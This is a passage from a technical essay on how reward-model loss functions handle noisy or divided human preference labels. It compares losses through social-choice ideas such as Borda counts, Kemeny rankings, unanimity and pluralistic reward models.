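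These percentages show that a reward model can keep improving in the predicted way when a third of its labels favour the lower-scoring response. They don't show that the noise was harmless, because they measure how well the curve fits, not how high it is.

Random flips at the same overall rate would differently affect what a model trained with the logistic loss learns. The table assumes plenty of labels and a model that can fit every pair.

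| True score gap | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the lower-scoring response, Bradley-Terry | 38% | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| Margin learned | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Labels for the lower-scoring response, random flips | 33.6% | 33.6% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| Margin learned | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels that favor the lower-scoring response are useful because their frequency shows how close the two responses are in score. Without them, the labels would show only which response scores higher. When researchers add random flips to noiseless labels, the labels still show the order, but they don't distinguish an obvious pair from a close one.

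Gao and colleagues found less difference in practice between random label flips and noise that follows the Bradley-Terry model. They used DPO to train language models with 770 million parameters on summaries and on dialogue, with labels from a larger reward model. A temperature setting controlled how many labels the Bradley-Terry noise changed. At equal noise rates, the two kinds of noise lowered the win rate by similar amounts.

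Their temperature settings also show how easily noise in the quoted range can arise. If their reward model's scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, annotators' ordinary choices, even without mistakes, would differ from the noiseless labels in about 21% of the summary pairs and 29% of the dialogue pairs.

Liang et al. and Xu et al. both cite another of these results, that adding ten percentage points of noise can cut the win rate by 30 points. Losses of 20 to 30 points occurred only when more than 40% of labels were already noisy. When less than 30% were noisy, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points.

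The type of noise affected which remedies worked. Gao and colleagues improved results for some types by dropping pairs on which a reward model had low confidence, but Liang and colleagues point out that this didn't help with random flips. That makes sense if low confidence mainly marks close pairs, because dropping those leaves the same share of random flips among the rest.

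## What does each loss learn from a pair on which people are divided?

If 70% of careful annotators would choose response A and 30% would choose response B, both sets of labels are sound, so there are no wrong labels to discount. Some losses teach a reward model the 70% share, while others teach it only that most annotators prefer A. When the model uses the same weights to fit several kinds of pairs, the loss's left tail can also change which response the model favors.

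### The best margin for a split vote

Let q be the share of annotators who choose A, and let m be the margin in A's favour. The labels for A raise the margin with a pull of pull(m), and the labels for B lower it with a pull of pull(−m). If the model can fit each pair freely and has plenty of labels, the margin settles where the two sides balance:

$$q\,\text{pull}(m) = (1-q)\,\text{pull}(-m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\text{pull}(-m)}{\text{pull}(m)} = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

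For the logistic loss, the ratio on the left is e^m, so the best margin is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. For the exponential loss, the ratio is e^(2m), so the best margin is half as large. The hinge loss has a ratio of 1 until the margin reaches 1, where the labels for A no longer contribute a gradient. The sigmoid loss has a ratio of 1 everywhere, so the margin keeps growing in the majority's favor.

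| Best margin when A's share is | 51% | 70% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.02 | 0.42 | 1.47 |
| Logistic | 0.04 | 0.85 | 2.94 |
| Savage | 0.04 | 0.85 | 2.94 |
| Squared | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| ROPO's loss, α = 14 | 0.32 | 3.00 | 5.60 |
| Conservative DPO, flip rate 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 1.82 |
| Robust DPO, flip rate 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.10 | no limit |

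The sigmoid loss treats a 51% majority like a 95% one, which is the price of the symmetry that protects it against random flips.

Robust DPO has a milder version of the problem. With an assumed flip rate of 10%, it trains the model toward a 75% preference when the labels split 70–30, because it counts some of the dissent as labeling error. If only 5% of the labels dissent, which is below the assumed flip rate, it counts all of the dissent as error. Conservative DPO instead trains the model toward a 66% preference on the 70–30 split.

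In the alpha-loss family, which runs from the exponential loss through the logistic to the sigmoid, the best margin is α times the log-odds. Raising α makes the left tail fade faster and also exaggerates every majority by the same factor, so a developer can't get one effect without the other within this family.

A loss can redescend and still recover the split, and the Savage loss is an example. It is the squared error of a probability forecast, (1 − p)² for each label that favours A and p² for each that favours B, and its average is lowest when p equals q. Its pull fades in both tails, but faster in the right one, which keeps the ratio at e^m.

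Hölder-DPO can learn a finite margin or an unlimited one, depending on γ. Its best margin is the log-odds of the vote divided by 2 − γ. When 70% of people prefer one response, this margin is 0.85 at γ = 1, where Hölder-DPO is the Savage loss, and 1.69 at γ = 1.5. At the default of γ = 2, the margin has no limit. A developer who raises γ to 2 to catch more flipped labels therefore also makes the loss ignore the size of each majority.

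### From the margin to the responses

A trained model may not reproduce a split even when the margin records it. In DPO, the model's odds of writing A over B are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(m/β). If the reference model is equally likely to write either response, the logistic margin of 0.85 gives A a 70% chance against B when β is 1, the same as the vote, but a 99.98% chance when β is 0.1.

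At that beta, the choice of loss makes little practical difference for a 70/30 pair, since even the exponential loss gives A a 98.6% chance. It matters a lot for a 51/49 pair, where A's chance is 55% under the exponential loss, 60% under the logistic loss, and practically 100% under the hinge and sigmoid losses.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on this narrowing, which some researchers call preference collapse. If a reward model understates a minority preference, the error carries over into reinforcement learning, which can magnify it.

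### Two groups and one weight

Suppose a reward model has learned from other data how to score quality, and only one weight is left to set. That weight, w, is the number of points a response gains for including a safety warning. It has 100 labels to learn from:

- Eighty come from people who dislike warnings. Their two responses are equally good, and they choose the one without the warning. The margin is −w.
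- Twenty come from people who want warnings. Their response with the warning is 3 points worse in quality, and they choose it anyway. The margin is w − 3.

At w = 0, the model favors neither response in the majority's pairs and strongly favors the response the minority rejected in the minority's pairs. The second column below gives the value of w at which training settles. The third gives the share of the labels that the group wanting warnings would need for w to become positive when training starts at w = 0.

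| Loss | w with 20% wanting warnings | Share needed for a positive w |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | +0.81 | 5% |
| Squared | 0 | 20% |
| Logistic | −1.12 | 34% |
| Hinge | −1 | 50% |
| Savage | −4.35 | 74% |
| Sigmoid | falls without limit | 85% |

Under the exponential loss, the model ranks the response with a warning higher even when the two are otherwise equal, against the wishes of 80% of annotators. Each minority label starts with a pull of 20, compared with 1 for each majority label. Under the sigmoid loss, each minority label starts with less than a fifth of the pull of a majority label, and loses most of that pull as w falls.

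The last two rows also show that training with a redescending loss can follow the minority's preference. If 60% of the labels came from people who want warnings, training from zero under the sigmoid loss would still drive w down, although a large positive w would give a lower average loss. Training moves w toward the preference of whichever group the model contradicts less at the start, which here depends on the quality scores.

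This conflict arises because the same weight applies to both kinds of pairs. With a separate weight for each, the model could learn to omit warnings when the responses are equally good and include them in the other cases.

### Should a contradicted minority count for more?

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference-learning objective implies a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its developers meant to choose one. In the warnings example, the loss's left tail is part of that rule, and there are serious arguments on each side.

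A loss with a steep tail gives weight to how much people will give up to get what they want. The minority accepted a response that was 3 points worse to get the warning, while the majority only showed which response they prefer when nothing else is at stake. If leaving out a needed warning could lead to an injury and an unneeded one takes only a few seconds to read, the exponential loss gives the better answer.

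The case for a redescending tail starts from equality, since each person gave one label and nobody should gain influence by making choices that are hard to reconcile with everyone else's. Someone who insists on reckless advice even when the response is 3 points lower in quality would gain the same influence as someone who insists on warnings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) points out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Some of the 20 labels may be slips, which also tend to have very negative margins once the model has learned what good responses look like.

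No loss can measure intensity from binary labels alone, which weakens the argument from intensity. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, half of one population gains 3 from option B compared with option A, and the other half loses 1. In a second population, half gains 1 and half loses 3. B is better on average in the first population and worse in the second, but the votes are 50/50 in both. They proved that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover which option has the higher average value. A steep tail responds to how far the model's scores contradict a label, which is only a rough stand-in for how much the annotator cares.

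On a single pair, changing the tail of the loss can't make the model prefer the minority's choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but may deprive a few students of the chance to afford college. Every loss in the first table would rank the responses the same way, because all of them give the majority's choice a positive margin.

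### The logistic loss as a voting rule

When a prompt has more than two responses, which one wins depends on the voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when labels depend on "hidden context", a reward model trained with the logistic loss ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes a response wins against the others. Hidden context is anything that affects a label but isn't part of the model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed.

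The proof is short. If the model can give each response any score, the slope of the average loss must be zero for every response y at the minimum. This gives

$$\sum_{z} \sigma(r_y - r_z) = \sum_{z} P(y \text{ beats } z)$$

where z runs over the other responses. The right side is the Borda count, apart from a constant factor. The left side grows with the score of y, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to appear.

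An example from the same work shows how this can go against both the majority and the average. Suppose 60% of people value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For response b, 90% value it at 3 and the rest at 1. Everyone values response c at 2.

| | Average value | Beats a | Beats b | Beats c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| b | 2.8 | 40% | | 90% | 1.3 |
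| c | 2 | 40% | 10% | | 0.5 |

Response a has the highest average value and is preferred to both b and c more often than not, yet the logistic loss ranks b first because b beats c so often. The fitted scores imply that b beats a 54% of the time, but the true rate is 40%.

The exponential and squared losses also put b first. Tang and colleagues note that the best score under the squared loss is the average win rate, up to a constant. As scores grow, the sigmoid loss approaches a count of overruled votes, so its best ranking is the one that overrules the fewest, which voting theorists call the Kemeny rule. The order a, b, c overrules 0.9 votes per person across the three pairs, and the order b, a, c overrules 1.1, so the sigmoid loss puts a first.

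This difference would not show up in a short training run. When all scores start equal, the first step under any of these losses moves each response's score in proportion to how far its Borda count is above or below average. Under the sigmoid loss, b is therefore ahead at first, and a overtakes it later.

The winner can also change with things that have nothing to do with the loss:

- **Merging votes.** Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The logistic loss then ranks responses by how many contests they win, which is the Copeland rule, and a comes first.
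- **Near-copies.** If the data contain two paraphrases of a, each of which does as well as a against b and c and ties with it, a's average win rate falls from 60% to 55%, but b's falls further, from 65% to 52.5%, and a comes first. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but it needs a measure of how similar two responses are.
- **Strategic answers.** If slightly more than 10% of annotators, all supporters of a, falsely mark c above b, then b's total drops below 1.2 and a wins.

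Borda's rule may be a reasonable choice, because it tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues describe both the appeal of such compromises and the usual complaint that they are bland. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the logistic ranking agrees with the average values when the spread of opinion is the same for every response. In the example, the two disagree because a divides people far more than b does.

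### When the votes go round in a circle

Suppose two thirds of people prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. This cycle can arise even when each person's ranking is consistent. No set of scores fits these proportions, because each of the three margins would have to be 0.69, but the margins must add up to zero. The logistic, exponential and squared losses give all three responses the same score, so each pair appears tied despite its two-thirds majority. Training with the sigmoid loss instead produces one of three equally good rankings, depending on chance or the starting point.

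*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) proves that richer features can make this worse. It splits the excess logistic loss into two parts. One is the information lost when different responses have the same features, which shrinks as the features get richer. The other is the loss from fitting a single score to inconsistent votes, which can grow because richer features expose cycles among responses that used to look identical. On data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. A larger reward model may therefore be no better at representing a divided population, even with perfect labels.

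Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score and instead trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer, on average, to those of any rival model. In the cycle above, it would produce each response a third of the time. But it doesn't preserve ordinary splits. If 70% of people prefer A to B, unregularised Nash learning always chooses A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, a 2025 paper on population-proportional alignment, tries to avoid such winner-takes-all outcomes by matching the model's behaviour to the sizes of the groups.

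### Losses that overrule everyone

If every annotator prefers one response to another, a reward model that can give each response any score will rank the preferred one higher, because it has the higher Borda count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that linear models lack this guarantee. For essentially every useful convex loss, including the exponential, logistic, hinge and squared losses, there are data on which the linear model with the lowest loss ranks two responses in the opposite order from every annotator.

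A version of their construction uses two features, detail and accuracy. Two thirds of annotators value both equally, and one third care only about brevity. Response a has 2 units of detail and 1 of accuracy, b has 1 of each, and c has neither. The larger group ranks them a, b, c, and the smaller group ranks them c, b, a.

By symmetry, the best logistic scores are evenly spaced, at 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The model produces exactly these scores with a weight of 0.47 on detail and zero on accuracy. Suppose each response now has a near-copy, and the copy of c has very slightly less detail and gains twice as much accuracy as it loses in detail. Both groups prefer this copy to c, but the model scores it lower because the lost detail reduces its score and the added accuracy doesn't raise it.

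The disagreement over a, b and c causes this failure because it fixes the model's only two weights. The left tail is not responsible, since any strictly convex loss with a minimum here would space the scores evenly. The sigmoid loss avoids the problem on these data because it can match the larger group's ranking exactly, but it probably won't always do so. Ge and colleagues showed that the Kemeny rule, which the sigmoid loss resembles, can also contradict a preference everyone shares when the scores must be linear.

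They also tried training only on majority choices. The resulting model follows the majority's ranking whenever a linear model can express it, but every linear rule that uses only majority choices violates unanimity on some data. Their solution ranks options from the top down by the number of contests they win, and forbids any order that contradicts a unanimous preference. To use it, developers would need to know which preferences are unanimous, and they can't learn that from datasets with one label per pair.

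Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found that more flexible models can also fail, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers of a fixed size. But producing a failure takes more data as the model grows. Their construction for polynomials of degree 10 needs 112 responses with complete rankings, far more than a preference dataset has for one prompt. In practice, such failures are therefore more likely with a linear layer on frozen features than with a fully trained language model.

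Changing the data worked better. If the feature differences between responses have the same length and point in all directions equally often, any linear model that minimises a convex, bounded-below loss penalising disagreement respects unanimity. This result also requires that the annotators don't all have identical preferences. Real data won't meet the conditions on length and direction exactly. Developers can rescale each difference to the same length, but evening out the directions may require new comparisons.

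Even with such data, strictly convex losses don't always follow the majority's ranking, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether they should. With two groups, a rule that always follows the majority must switch completely from one group's preferences to the other's when the other group's share passes 50%. A compromise that shifts gradually may be preferable. For a single pair, the sigmoid loss makes the complete switch, while the logistic loss shifts gradually.

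### Putting the split into the label

Developers who have several labels for each pair can replace the label "A is better" with a soft label q, the share of labellers who preferred A. The loss for the pair becomes qℓ(m) + (1 − q)ℓ(−m). Under the logistic loss, the gradient on the margin m has magnitude |q − p|, where p is the model's probability that A is better, so it falls to zero when p matches q. If q is 0.7, a large network that memorises the pair stops at a margin of about 0.85, whereas with a single label it would keep widening the margin.

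The choice of loss still matters, because the best margins are the same as in the first table. For example, a soft label of 0.7 has no finite best margin under the sigmoid loss.

Small panels also measure the split poorly. If 70% of people prefer A, four annotators will still be unanimous about a quarter of the time. The model has to improve on this estimate by generalising across similar pairs, and the evidence that it does so is discouraging. When Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on every annotator's label, the margins were no smaller on contested pairs than on other pairs.

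Cho and colleagues gave PLC-DPO a tie state, which pulls margins towards zero and so errs in the opposite direction from the sigmoid loss. If PLC-DPO assigned a 70/30 pair to that state, the model would learn that people are indifferent, when most of them may have a firm opinion.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each response a distribution of scores, so that a response people disagree about can have a wide one. In the simplest version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. If the annotator chose a over b, the loss is

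$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This partly replaces a fixed left tail with a learned one. When a label firmly contradicts the means, the model can reduce the loss by widening the distributions and leave the means where they are.

One pair isn't enough to determine which change is right, because a 70% vote fits a gap of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1 just as well as a gap of 5.2 with a spread of 10. The model has to estimate the spread from votes comparing each response, or similar ones, with different alternatives.

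They tested the idea on Anthropic's dialogue data, where some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. To prevent the model from guessing the criterion from the prompt, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 187 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful answers.

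| Reward model | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels, ranked by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten score levels, ranked by the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking responses by the low end of their distributions. Models that learned the spread but ranked responses by their means did worse than the ordinary model. With 187 prompts, the drop from 25.1% to 20.3% could be chance, but the drop to 13.4% is less likely to be.

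Ranking by the 1st percentile is a value judgement. It comes close to giving a veto to whoever likes a response least, which suits guarding against jailbreaks but would be a poor way to choose between a long answer and a short one. Developers can see the percentile and change it after training without collecting new labels, which is an advantage over choosing a left tail for the loss.

The spread is also hard to learn from ordinary disagreement. The two criteria in this experiment often conflict directly, but on pairs where people just had different tastes, a similar model from Zhang and colleagues was only modestly better than guessing at identifying the contested ones.

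### A model for each group

Separate reward models remove the conflict in the warnings example. One model learns that warnings lower a response's score and the other that they raise it by at least 3 points, so neither conflicts with a whole group of sincere labels. The labels that remain far in the left tail are then more likely to be mistakes, which makes a redescending loss easier to justify.

Most developers of such models sort annotators into groups, by demographics or past choices, and train one reward model per group. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 method that needs no groups. It fits a small set of weighted reward models whose combined preferences match the annotators' votes. If 70% of annotators prefer A, models with 70% of the total weight also prefer A. A system can then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight.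 Random selection reproduces the split across many conversations.

A developer can also fit a separate reward function to each person. Few annotators label enough pairs for a model of their own, so *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on low-rank reward modelling, which represents each person's preferences as a different mix of a few shared reward functions. A voting rule can combine the results when the system needs one answer for everybody.

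These methods need more information than most datasets contain. One comparison per annotator is too little, but Halpern and colleagues report that two per annotator can be enough to identify the types of annotators, under some conditions on the data. The dataset also has to record who gave each label. A model trained on a small group has few labels to learn from, so each labeling mistake affects it more.

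Halpern and colleagues warn that personal models can narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold, and cite proposals to limit personalisation. Personal models also can't settle cases where one person's preferred answer harms someone else, such as a request for dangerous instructions, so the developer still needs a single rule for everyone in those cases.
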